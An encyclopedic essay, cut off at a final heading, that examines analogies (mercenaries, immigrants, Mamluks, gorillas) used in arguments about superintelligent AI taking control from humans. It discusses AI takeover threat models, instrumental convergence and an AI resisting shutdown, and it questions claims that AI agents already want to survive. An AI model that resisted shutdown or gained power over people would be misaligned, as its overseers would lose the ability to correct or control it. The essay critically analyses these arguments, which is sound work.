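# Analogies Between Humanity and a More Capable Successor in Arguments About AI Risk

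## What an argument by analogy claims about humans and a more capable AI

Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often compare it with a stronger party that people already know, such as an army, a wave of immigrants, a cleverer animal, or a child who outgrows the parents. The AI is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no record of humans living beside such a system, so writers turn to other cases, and they draw opposite lessons from them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has likened AI to mercenaries who seize the kingdom that hired them. Others think of AI systems as humanity's descendants and are fairly hopeful about them. Matthew Barnett thinks such comparisons should not serve as arguments at all.

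In an invented example, two hundred farmers, none of whom can read, let a lawyer settle in their village because they need someone to deal with the tax office. Fifteen years later the lawyer owns most of the fields and the farmers pay rent on them. Someone who worries about superintelligence might tell this story as a warning against letting in somebody much cleverer than yourself. The story bears on AI only if whatever caused the farmers to lose their land is also present between humans and the AI. The cause may have been the lawyer's skill, but it may just as well have been the lawyer's desire for land, the courts that enforced the deeds, or the fact that the farmers had nobody else to ask.

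### How the argument works

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The fact that a lawyer eats and a computer doesn't is therefore no objection to the village story. The relations that have to match are who depends on whom, who can check whose work, and who wants what.

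An analogical argument uses such a likeness to infer something new. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the usual form:

1. The source case (the familiar situation) resembles the target case (the unfamiliar one) in certain known respects.
2. The source case has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target case has that feature too, or something like it.

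Here the village is the source case, humans with a superintelligent AI are the target case, and the further feature is the loss of the land. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when a conclusion by analogy follows at all.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, introduced much of the vocabulary for arguments by analogy in the 1960s. She compared two cases side by side in a table. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest table, which compares Earth and the Moon for someone who wonders whether there are humans on the Moon. The *positive analogy* is the known similarities, such as that both are spherical. The *negative analogy* is the known differences, such as that Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none. The *neutral analogy* is the features of the source case, here Earth, that may or may not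 carry over. Having humans is one, because the person does not yet know whether the Moon has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* applies the same scheme to billiard balls as a model of gas molecules. Both have mass, only the balls have colour, and physicists had to find out whether the two scatter off one another in the same way.

In the village story, the positive analogy is that a less capable group invites in a more capable party to help with things the group cannot check. The negative analogy includes the fact that the lawyer is a single human being with a human childhood. For AI, whether the newcomer wants anything that belongs to the hosts is part of the neutral analogy. Listeners tend to assume without noticing that it does, because the lawyer is a person and people often want land.

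Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and the advice in textbooks is still that more similarities make an analogy stronger. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of the problem, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour usually gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because these shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

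Hesse's remedy was to look at relations within each case as well as between the two. She required that the known similarities be causally related to the inferred feature, and that no essential property of the source case be known to be missing from the target. For instance, physicists had modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, and by her standard that analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha thinks both conditions are roughly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as its colour and crooked path, and predicted that lightning too would strike pointed metal rods. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the predicted one.

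Bartha's own account replaces these conditions with two others. *Prior association* requires a clear connection, in the source case, between the shared features and the feature one wants to infer. Depending on the subject, that connection may be a mathematical proof or a statistical regularity. When the inferred feature is an event, such as farmers losing their land, the connection will nearly always be causal, so the shared features must have produced the outcome. *Potential for generalization* requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that may invalidate the inference.

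Judges reason in a similar way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects; the other differences between a crane and a bottle of ginger beer were irrelevant.

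A successful analogy establishes less than its users tend to want. Easwaran's review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* explains that Bartha asks only that the two cases share at least one critical feature and that no critical feature be known to differ. Meeting this standard makes the conclusion plausible, in the sense that it deserves investigation. Similarly, if someone buying a used car is still considering one car, and another shares some of the features she cares about and, as far as she knows, differs in none of them, she should keep the second car on her list too, but not buy it yet.

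This low bar is awkward for arguments about AI, because the less anyone knows about the target case, the fewer critical differences they can point to, and the more easily an analogy survives. Textbook guidelines instead count ignorance of either case against the argument. On that ground, Mill rejected Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century argument that other planets might harbour life because they too orbit the sun, rotate and in several cases have moons. Both verdicts seem right, since Reid gave people a reason to look for life but could not give a probability that it was there. As Easwaran describes, people learned from looking that an atmosphere and liquid water mattered, both of which Mars turned out to have had billions of years ago, and that warmth apparently did not, since organisms live inside Antarctic ice.

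Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can confirm a hypothesis. Hesse held that it sometimes can, provided the likeness lies in concrete features and not in abstract structure alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on models, Bartha denies this because the reasoner already knows the facts that make up the analogy, so noticing the likeness supplies no new evidence. He thinks an analogy can at most justify a starting probability that is not negligible. If he is right, a story about a village could move a person from "this is science fiction" to "this needs looking into", but not from a probability of 5 per cent to 30 per cent.

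An analogy can also mislead for a long time. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks, so they searched the light atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a musical note. Quantum theory later explained this light in a different way.

### Four questions

Bartha's account relies on finding the features that produced the outcome, but it doesn't specify what they are. For stories in which a stronger party displaces a weaker one, four questions cover most of the relevant features: where the stronger party's goals come from, whether it needs what the weaker party has, whether its advantage is enough to prevail, and what restrains it. The table applies these questions to the village and then to the case the village is meant to illuminate.

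| Question | The lawyer in the village | A superintelligent AI among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Where do its goals come from? | A human upbringing; the wish for land and income is common | Training by its makers, who may or may not get the goals they had in mind |
| Does it need what the weaker party has? | Yes: the fields, and people to work them | It would use energy, hardware and materials, much of which humans now hold; its need for human labour is uncertain |
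| Is its advantage enough to prevail? | Only because courts enforce the deeds | Open; it depends on which abilities count and what the system can reach |
| What restrains it? | Very little, since the farmers cannot read what they sign | Possibly human oversight, law, rival AI systems, or its own dependence on people |

Intelligence only partly explains the lawyer's advantage. One lawyer could not hold the fields against two hundred angry farmers without the state's help. Without the courts, even the cleverest person in the village would depend on the farmers' goodwill. The story is therefore partly about institutions that sided with the clever party, and anyone who applies it to AI should explain what would play the role of the courts.

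Nearly every cell on the AI side needs its own argument, which the village story cannot provide. More stories of the same kind may not help much. The textbooks count several analogies for one conclusion as stronger than one, which is reasonable when the analogies are independent. But mercenaries, conquistadors and land-hungry lawyers are all human, so they amount to a single example of where goals come from. A single story also cannot show how many villages took in a lawyer and kept their land.

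### Terms for the target case

Most of the terms researchers have developed for the AI column concern goals. *Misalignment* means that an AI system has goals or behaviour that its makers did not intend. *Goal specification* is the problem of stating or training a goal so that pursuing it gives what the makers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that developers may optimise a model to predict the next word in a text when they want a product that gives people accurate help, and these two aims only partly coincide. The village has no equivalent problem, because the farmers did not make the lawyer. Developers can shape an AI's goals in a way the farmers could not shape the lawyer's, but they can also give it goals they did not intend.

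The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes two further claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so great ability is not evidence of kindness or greed. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If instrumental convergence holds for the AI systems that people actually build, an AI might want the fields whatever its final goal, and the argument would no longer have to assume that the AI shares the lawyer's human appetites. Both claims are about agents in general rather than analogies, and they have to be judged on their own evidence.

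### Butler and Turing

The comparison between humanity and a more capable successor appeared as early as 13 June 1863, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, after the vegetable and the animal, in which selection for usefulness to humans has taken the place of natural selection. He argues that people are building their own successor as ruler of the earth by giving machines a self-regulating power that will serve the machines as intellect has served humans. He predicts that humanity will then be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humanity.

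Butler thought at first that this might be rather pleasant. He wrote that machines would treat humans kindly, as people on the whole treat their horses and dogs, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and above all bring new machines into existence. He even expected them to be free of avarice and ambition. He thus explicitly answered two of the four questions, and his optimistic conclusion depended on his answer about need. He recognized that this need would last only until machines could reproduce, and conceded that they might one day do so, since it was in humans' interest and machines were already helping to make machines. By the end of the letter he was calling for war to the death against every machine, and adding that if this was impossible, humans were already slaves. He drew both conclusions from the same analogy within about three pages. A footnote discusses the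 vestigial organs of his tobacco pipe, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it.

Almost ninety years later, in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, Alan Turing (1951) said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than humans do. Even if people kept the upper hand by switching off the power at strategic moments, they "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the danger of being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because people have lived with pigs and rats for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Turing is describing an injury to human pride here. A later argument makes the much stronger claim that humans would lose control to machines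 as other animals lost it to humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lays out its premises, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem.

Turing went further in another talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He supposed that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel. He gives reasons to think the machines would become more able, but none to think they would want control.

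Turing may not have felt that he had to. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* takes the line about pigs and rats as dry humour at the expense of people who were already alarmed. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reads the broadcasts as satire with a serious purpose, arguing that Turing believed such machines were possible and was targeting intellectuals who expected to stay in charge. On that reading, he hoped the machines would spread power more widely, which fits poorly with the warnings that now quote him.

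The statistician I. J. Good made his 1964 argument without a source case. In a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

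## The stronger newcomer admitted to a community

Yuval Noah Harari tells a story similar to the hypothetical one about the lawyer who came to own the village, but about a real country. He told it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In his account, the Britons were struggling against the Picts and Scots from the north. Their king, Vortigern, had heard that people in Germany and Scandinavia fought well, so he hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. After defeating the Picts and Scots, the mercenaries noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and they took it over.

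Harari says everyone understands that a human mercenary may rebel: "you pay them, but they have a mind of their own". But he thinks leaders who want AI to fight their wars never consider that it could take power from them, because they do not accept that AI can think. A knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder. Harari compares AI to a knife that makes this decision itself, which he calls an agent.

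The mercenary analogy works well against the complacent assumption that whatever a ruler brings in for a purpose will keep to that purpose. It is weaker as a prediction, because something can make its own decisions without having ambitions of its own. A chess program, for example, picks its moves without help but has no goals outside the game. Harari partly fills this gap by claiming that AI agents have already acquired a will to survive, which would need its own evidence. For the rest, the analogy relies on what listeners already know about what armed men tend to want.

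### AI immigrants

Most of the talk used a milder comparison, between AI systems and immigrants. Harari told his audience that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis involving millions of AI systems, which he said write love poems and lie better than people do and need no visas. He grants that they will bring benefits, such as AI doctors, teachers and even border guards to keep out human immigrants. People who worry about human immigration usually fear that the newcomers will take jobs, change the culture or be politically disloyal. Harari is not sure that this holds for all human immigrants, but he thinks "it will definitely be true of the AI immigrants". He expects them to take many jobs and to change religion and even romance, with some parents perhaps finding that their child has an AI boyfriend. He also expects them to be loyal to a company or government across the ocean,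 most probably in China or the United States.

Unlike most people who use this kind of analogy, Harari proposes a counterpart to the courts that upheld the lawyer's deeds. He asks whether countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, which can own property, file lawsuits and enjoy freedom of speech. Many countries already recognise corporations as legal persons, New Zealand has recognised rivers, and India has recognised certain gods. Until now, humans have made the decisions for all of these, as executives or trustees. An AI could make its own, so a company could operate without any humans. A country that refused to recognise AI persons would still have to decide whether to admit companies run by American AI persons, and whether to open its markets to financial devices that no human regulator can understand.

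In a later interview, reported in Czech in ČT24's *„Jsme krávy budoucnosti,“ míní historik Harari. Varuje před AI migranty*, he says he expects humans to lose control of the bureaucracy and does not expect robots to shoot people in the streets. He thinks humans rule the planet because banks, laws and states let millions of strangers cooperate, and that AI is better suited to such systems than people are. An AI banker could remember every transaction the bank has ever made, which no human banker does. A cow can see the farmer but does not know that money exists, although a payment between two bank accounts may determine what happens to the cow. He thinks people could be in the cow's position within ten or twenty years.

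This is the most useful part of Harari's case, partly because it doesn't require the AI to rebel. An AI that ran a company exactly as its owner wished could still help push other people out of the economy. But then the harm would come from the owner and the laws that allowed it, and a story about treacherous mercenaries would draw attention to the AI instead.

Others have used the immigrant comparison for different purposes. Earlier the same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked for more "AI immigrants" to work on factory floors. eNCA's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* reports his argument that robots would relieve a labour shortage, do work that people no longer want and create jobs. In February Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, warned of a flood of "digital immigrants" with the abilities of Nobel laureates who would work for less than the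 minimum wage. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that anyone worried about immigrants taking jobs should worry far more about AI. By September some on the American far right were attacking data centres as incubators of "algorithmic immigrants". *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'* (Novak, 2026) traces the slogan to an ally of Steve Bannon. Huang and Harris both expect machines to do a great deal of work cheaply, but they disagree about whether this is good, and the immigrant comparison does not settle that question.

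### "New guys" and "artificial immigrants"

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has written two versions of the comparison that are more careful about which features matter. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace (2026) uses "guy", for any gender or none, to mean something that has its own goals and acts on them in the world. A dog is a guy, but it has so little thinking at its disposal that it hardly changes the situation for humans. A tool can do useful thinking without being a guy, but companies are trying hard to turn AI into guys, called AI agents, because a worker that acts on its own is worth much more than a set of tools that someone has to use.

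Until now, the only way to make a guy who mattered strategically was to have a child, so the world's total could not rise very fast. The number in one place could rise faster, and a large influx has often caused great concern. With AI, anyone who has a use for new guys could create them with almost no effort, so Grace expects their number to explode. Unlike all previous arrivals, they would not be human. Nobody understands well how their minds work, or knows what they would do if humans could not disempower them in response.

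Grace combines this with a change in who controls thinking. Each person is born with one brain's worth of it. Most people sell a good part of theirs to an employer but keep some for following politics, bargaining and looking after their own interests. AI makes thinking cheap and abundant, and lets a few actors accumulate large amounts of it. An ordinary person might then face opponents with far more thinking than they have to defend themselves, like a farmer who cannot read the contract. Grace considers abundant thinking great on its own, and a more unequal distribution of it bad but not fatal. She thinks the risk of extinction comes from all the changes arriving together, with most of the new thinking going to new guys whose values do not favour a long and flourishing human future.

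Near the end of this argument, Grace moves from the claim that nobody knows what the new guys' values are to the claim that these values are not conducive to human flourishing. The second claim does not follow from the first. It may still be true, for instance if most of the goals that training could produce leave little room for people. But that is a claim about how AI systems get their goals, and experience with human newcomers is not evidence for or against it.

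Grace's *AI: Artificial Immigrants* (2026) explicitly compares advanced AI to immigration as it appears in "the conservative nightmare". In that nightmare, a society lets in many new agents who don't clearly share its values, because it expects cheap labour. The newcomers undercut wages, put locals out of work, gain influence in the economy, politics and culture, and end up controlling everything. They sideline even the people who first profited from them, while half the locals befriend them and try to hand everything over to them. Grace takes no position on whether any of this describes human immigration. She thinks it describes AI, and that AI is worse than the nightmare, since foreigners presumably share a good deal with locals just by being human. AI systems would also be cheaper and probably more competent than any immigrant, would arrive in far greater numbers, and might have no conscious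 lives that could count as a benefit to anybody.

Harris and Grace both appeal to consistency, arguing that anyone who fears this about immigrants has more reason to fear it about AI. The appeal can persuade someone who holds the fear, even if the fear is mistaken, but it gives everyone else no evidence. If immigrants do not end up controlling the countries that admit them, then cheap labour and unfamiliar values did not produce that outcome, and the immigrant case gives no reason to expect it from AI.

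The economic evidence on immigration is fairly reassuring, but it gives little reason for comfort about AI. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) that immigration has very little effect on the overall wages of native-born workers over ten years or more, though some groups may lose. Immigrants also buy goods and services, such as housing and dental care, and as Grace points out in her essay on new guys, a larger population needs more thinking done as well as supplying more of it. AI systems could add to the supply without adding nearly as much to the demand, which weakens the optimistic analogy too.

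### What happened to Vortigern

Harari described his story as part myth and part history. The distinction matters because only events that happened can show what hired warriors do.

The oldest account is by Gildas, a British cleric who probably wrote *On the Ruin and Conquest of Britain* in the first half of the sixth century, up to a hundred years after the events. Gildas writes that a "proud tyrant" and his council invited the Saxons in to fight the northern peoples. The first Saxons came in three ships, and more followed. The Britons gave them monthly supplies. Later the Saxons complained that the supplies were too small, threatened to break the treaty unless they got more, and then devastated the country. Gildas considered the complaint a pretext and was sure they had meant from the beginning to attack the island. But he was writing a sermon, in which the disaster is God's punishment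 for the sins of the Britons, and he had no obvious way of knowing what the Saxons intended.

Bede, a Northumbrian monk descended from the newcomers, finished his *Ecclesiastical History of the English People* in 731. He follows Gildas closely but names the king as Vortigern and the Saxon leaders as Hengist and Horsa, and dates their arrival to about 449. He adds that the first arrivals sent word home that the island was fertile and the Britons cowardly. Harari's rich country and weak people go back to this detail, which first appears nearly three centuries after the event. In the *History of the Britons*, a ninth-century Welsh compilation, Vortigern gives away Kent in exchange for Hengist's daughter.

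Historians generally doubt the details. The names Hengist and Horsa mean "stallion" and "horse", and pairs of founding brothers are common in legend. A chronicle from Gaul reports that Britain had fallen under Saxon power by about 441, before the date Bede gives for the Saxons' landing. In *Worlds of Arthur* (2013) the historian Guy Halsall suggests that the proud tyrant was Magnus Maximus, a Roman general who seized power in the 380s. Still, late Roman governments regularly settled foreign warriors on their land in return for military service, and the supplies and treaty in Gildas look like such an arrangement. So rulers in Britain may well have hired Saxons who later turned on them, though nobody can show that this is how the Anglo-Saxons came to rule England.

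Ancient DNA makes the Anglo-Saxon settlement look less like a coup. In *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool* (2022), Joscha Gretzinger and colleagues analysed the remains of 460 medieval people from north-western Europe, 278 of them from England. Early medieval people from eastern England derived up to 76 per cent of their ancestry from the lands across the North Sea, though the share varied a lot between regions and even within one cemetery. This points to a large migration that included women. The team also found people of local, immigrant and mixed descent in the same burial grounds. Women with immigrant ancestry had grave goods more often than women with local ancestry, but the researchers found no such difference in which men were buried with weapons. If a foreign warrior caste had simply seized the country and kept the locals down, one might expect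 to find weapons mostly in the graves of men of foreign descent.

DNA evidence suggests that many Britons in the east joined the new society and had descendants in it, even though their language nearly vanished there. It can't show whether anyone invited the first boats or how many people died. The process took generations and wasn't one-sided. Gildas himself reports that the Britons rallied, won a great victory at Mount Badon around the time of his birth, and had been free of foreign wars since. "They take over" leaves all this out. Some of these omitted details are comforting, but the most comforting one, that the Britons had descendants in the new society, doesn't carry over to AI because humans and AI systems can't have children together.

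### Mercenaries, slave soldiers and refugees

Even if the Vortigern story were perfectly documented, it would be only one case, and Harari picked it because it ended badly. A base rate would have to come from a *reference class*, the full set of comparable past cases. Here that means every group that a community hired, bought or invited because the group could do something better than the community could. It excludes conquerors such as Hernán Cortés, who came on their own initiative. Nobody has compiled the full set, and chroniclers had little reason to write about soldiers who collected their pay and went home. A few well-known cases can at least show how much the outcomes vary.

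Niccolò Machiavelli's view of hired soldiers in *The Prince* (written in 1513) supports Harari's argument. He argues that an incompetent mercenary captain will ruin you by losing, and that you cannot trust an able one, because he will seek his own greatness at your expense or by attacking people you wanted left alone. His main example is Francesco Sforza, whom the Milanese hired to fight Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians in 1448, then joined them against his employers and made himself duke of Milan.

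Machiavelli thought auxiliaries were even more dangerous than mercenaries. Auxiliaries are troops that another ruler sends to help you, so they arrive united and already under someone else's command. If they lose, you are defeated, and if they win, you are their prisoner. Harari's AI mercenaries have minds of their own, but his AI immigrants obey a foreign company or state, which makes them auxiliaries. Making an AI perfectly obedient to its developer would remove the danger of a mercenary without reducing the danger of an auxiliary. A government that feared AI mercenaries would want to know what goals the systems have, while one that feared auxiliaries would ask who owns and updates them, and could gain a lot by building its own.

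Machiavelli also discusses John Hawkwood, an English captain who served Florence for years without turning on it. He argues that nobody can know whether Hawkwood was loyal, because Hawkwood never won a victory that would have put the Florentines at his mercy. This is a fair point about any party that behaves well before it is strong enough to take over. But it makes Machiavelli's thesis hard to refute, because he counts captains who rebelled as evidence for it and sets aside one who did not. He also had a stake in the question, because he had organised a militia of Florentine subjects to replace mercenaries. The militia fled from Spanish troops at Prato in 1512.

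The Mamluks of Egypt may be the closest historical parallel to AI, because their masters tried to shape them. *Mamluk* means "owned". Egypt's sultans bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them for years as cavalry. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought so many in the 1240s that they became the core of his army. He died in 1249, during a French crusade, and the Mamluks helped defeat the invaders. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving posts to his own followers. According to later chroniclers, when drunk he would slice the tops off candles with his sword and promise to do the same to his father's Mamluks. They killed him in May 1250. Mamluk officers took power that year, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

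The historian David Ayalon, in *L'esclavage du mamelouk* (1951), described how the training produced strong loyalty to the master who had bought and freed a Mamluk, and to the comrades who had trained beside him. Al-Salih's men had fought well for him, but their loyalty did not extend to his son, whom they hardly knew and who threatened their position. His family needed soldiers loyal to the dynasty, but while al-Salih was alive, soldiers loyal only to him behaved in much the same way. Developers who train an AI on examples of good behaviour have a similar problem, because more than one goal may fit all the examples. The parallel is limited because the Mamluks already had human fears and attachments before anyone trained them.

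Other hired foreigners stayed loyal for centuries. In 988 Vladimir of Kiev sent the Byzantine emperor Basil II about 6,000 warriors, mostly of Scandinavian origin. They helped Basil defeat a rebel, and men like them became the emperors' bodyguard, the Varangian Guard. The princess Anna Komnene writes in the *Alexiad* that they treated loyalty to the emperor as a sacred inheritance from their fathers. When her father Alexios besieged Constantinople in 1081, an adviser warned him not to waste time trying to corrupt them. Alexios instead approached the German mercenaries on another stretch of wall, and they let him in. After 1066 many of the Guard's recruits were English, some of them descended from Vortigern's supposed conquerors.

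Character alone probably does not explain this. According to the *Russian Primary Chronicle*, some of Vladimir's earlier Varangians had helped him take Kiev and then declared that the city belonged to them and owed them tribute. He put them off until they asked to leave for Constantinople, and warned the emperor to scatter them and not keep many in the city. Much the same sort of men threatened a new prince who depended on them but supported an emperor who had other armies.

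The Huguenots, French Protestants who fled after Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685, are a peaceful example of stronger newcomers. Nearly 20,000 went to Brandenburg-Prussia, whose ruler offered them tax relief, their own churches and their own courts. Many knew textile techniques that the locals did not, and local guilds resented them. The Huguenots did not take over, and more than a century later their descendants had largely assimilated. Erik Hornung's *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014) found that textile workshops at that time were more productive in the towns where more Huguenots had settled.

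### What separated the outcomes

The table compares four of these groups with the Catalan Company, a band of mercenaries whom the duke of Athens hired in 1310. After they captured more than thirty castles for him, he tried to dismiss most of them without paying what he owed.

| Newcomers | What they lived on | What other force the hosts had | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxons in Britain, fifth century (as Gildas tells it) | Monthly supplies, which they called too small | Little, after the Roman army had left | They seized much of the east; the Britons held them off elsewhere for a time |
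| Mamluks in Egypt, 1250 | The sultan's pay and favour, which his heir threatened | Turanshah's own followers, who did not save him | They ruled for 267 years |
| Catalan Company in Athens, 1311 | Wages, which the duke withheld | A large army of knights, which they destroyed | They killed the duke and held Athens for over 70 years |
| Varangian Guard in Constantinople, from 988 | Very high pay | The rest of the Byzantine army | They served for more than two centuries and never took the throne |
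| Huguenots in Brandenburg, from 1685 | Their trades, with tax relief | The ruler's standing army | They assimilated over several generations |

All five groups were better than their hosts at something, so that doesn't distinguish the ones that took over. The clearest difference is whether the hosts had another force to rely on. Vortigern, if he existed, had hired the Saxons because he had no such force. The duke of Athens is an exception, because he had a second army but it couldn't defeat the newcomers.

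The takeovers also tended to follow a breakdown in the bargain. The Saxons demanded more supplies, the Catalans were owed wages, and the Mamluks had reason to fear for their lives. On the older accounts, none of these groups took over merely because they saw that they could. Sforza perhaps did, so the pattern isn't a rule. The groups that caused no such trouble had secure terms and something to lose by breaking them. A Varangian could also satisfy his ambition elsewhere. Harald Hardrada made a fortune in the Guard, went home, and became king of Norway.

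Five cases chosen for being famous are not enough to estimate a probability, but they do count against the idea that inviting in a stronger party generally ends in dispossession. They also suggest two more specific questions about AI. The first is whether people would keep some means of defence that doesn't depend on AI. The second is whether AI systems could have a motive like the Mamluks', for example because their developers plan to replace them. Harari's worry about finance that no human understands is about the first question, and it is stronger in that form than as a story about ingratitude.

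### What the comparison takes for granted

All these newcomers arrived with human ambitions that nobody had to teach them, such as a Saxon's desire for land for his children or a Mamluk officer's desire for rank. An AI's aims come from its training, so it might have less ambition than a mercenary, or aims that no mercenary would recognise. Grace's phrase "unknown values" describes those aims more accurately than Harari's picture of warriors sizing up a rich country.

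The newcomers also wanted the same things as their hosts. Saxons and Britons fought over fields because both lived on grain, and the Mamluks took the sultan's office because it was the most coveted position in Cairo. An AI has no obvious use for a farm or a throne, but it would have a use for electricity and computer chips, and perhaps for the bank accounts and companies that Harari wants governments to think about. Whether this would bring it into conflict with people depends on how much it needed and how much was available.

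Finally, the comparison suggests that the hosts could have kept the newcomers out. Vortigern could have refused to hire the Saxons, but he would then have faced the Picts without them. Governments outside the United States and China face a roughly similar choice about whether to rely on foreign AI, except that software arrives over the internet and a rival that accepts it may pull ahead. The companies that make the systems are creating the newcomer rather than admitting it. They can train an AI, test copies of it in thousands of invented situations and alter it before anyone relies on it. Vortigern could do none of this with the Saxons. His one advantage over the companies was that people in Britain had dealt with Saxons before.

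## The more intelligent species

In the stories about mercenaries and immigrants both sides are human, so the stronger party is only a little more able than the weaker one. Comparisons with gorillas, chimpanzees or ants allow a much wider gap. They also need no treachery, because people have destroyed the homes of countless animals without bearing them any ill will. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the general form of this comparison the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets it out in four steps:

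1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. So if another "species" appears whose abilities exceed those of humans, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Step 1 is a claim about what caused human dominance, the kind of connection Bartha's prior association requires. Step 2 assumes that the same cause would have the same effect in a new case. The version on AI Impacts' wiki adds that the future would lose most of its value once humans lost control of it. This claim needs a separate defence, because AI systems that cared about the same things as people might run the future well.

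Ngo's version of the argument hardly uses the comparison with animals. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with what humans want, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. In his conclusion, he is most confident that AIs will surpass human intelligence and least confident that they will pursue large-scale goals. The animal comparison hides this weak point, because the more intelligent species in it is humans, who obviously pursue goals. Ngo notes that people owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence. He worries that his arguments about the goals of AI may rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he doesn't see how anyone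 could reason about generally intelligent systems without it.

### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Stuart Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether humans can keep control of their own future once they share the world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

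Even animals that people treat well can have no control over their future. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the mountain gorilla population fell to about 250 in the early 1980s but recovered to about 600 by 2016, thanks to rangers, vets and the money tourists pay to see them. The gorillas had no part in the decision to protect them and could do nothing if people changed their minds. Russell's problem would remain even if a superintelligence looked after humans as rangers look after gorillas.

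Russell wants developers to build machines whose only aim is to help people and which keep asking what that involves. He uses the gorillas to show what people stand to lose if this fails. He does not infer that machines would treat people as people have treated gorillas. When Fortson suggested that a vastly superior AI might stop working for humans, since humans are the gorillas in this scenario, Russell rejected the assumption.

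Bostrom uses an analogy with chimpanzees to answer people who think they could simply switch off a dangerous AI. In a TED talk reported in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. He also thinks people may come to depend on a system so heavily that they can't turn it off, and asks where the off switch to the internet is.

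Chimpanzees are a poor example of a more intelligent species foreseeing and defeating a less intelligent one's plans, because as far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has ever planned to get rid of humanity. Humans, by contrast, can discuss the danger from AI years before it arrives. Russell (2019) gives a better example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, writing that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at world-champion level, just by putting stones on the right squares. Someone who plays AlphaGo knows the rules and the aim and still loses, because the program calculates further ahead. But AlphaGo has never had to defend its own power supply. Go gives both players the same moves, while outside the game the outcome depends heavily on which actions each side can take.

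Russell also explains that a machine with no wish to live might still resist being switched off, because it could not achieve whatever objective people had given it if it were off. This argument is an example of instrumental convergence, and its strength does not depend on any comparison with chimpanzees.

### Sparrows, ants and aliens

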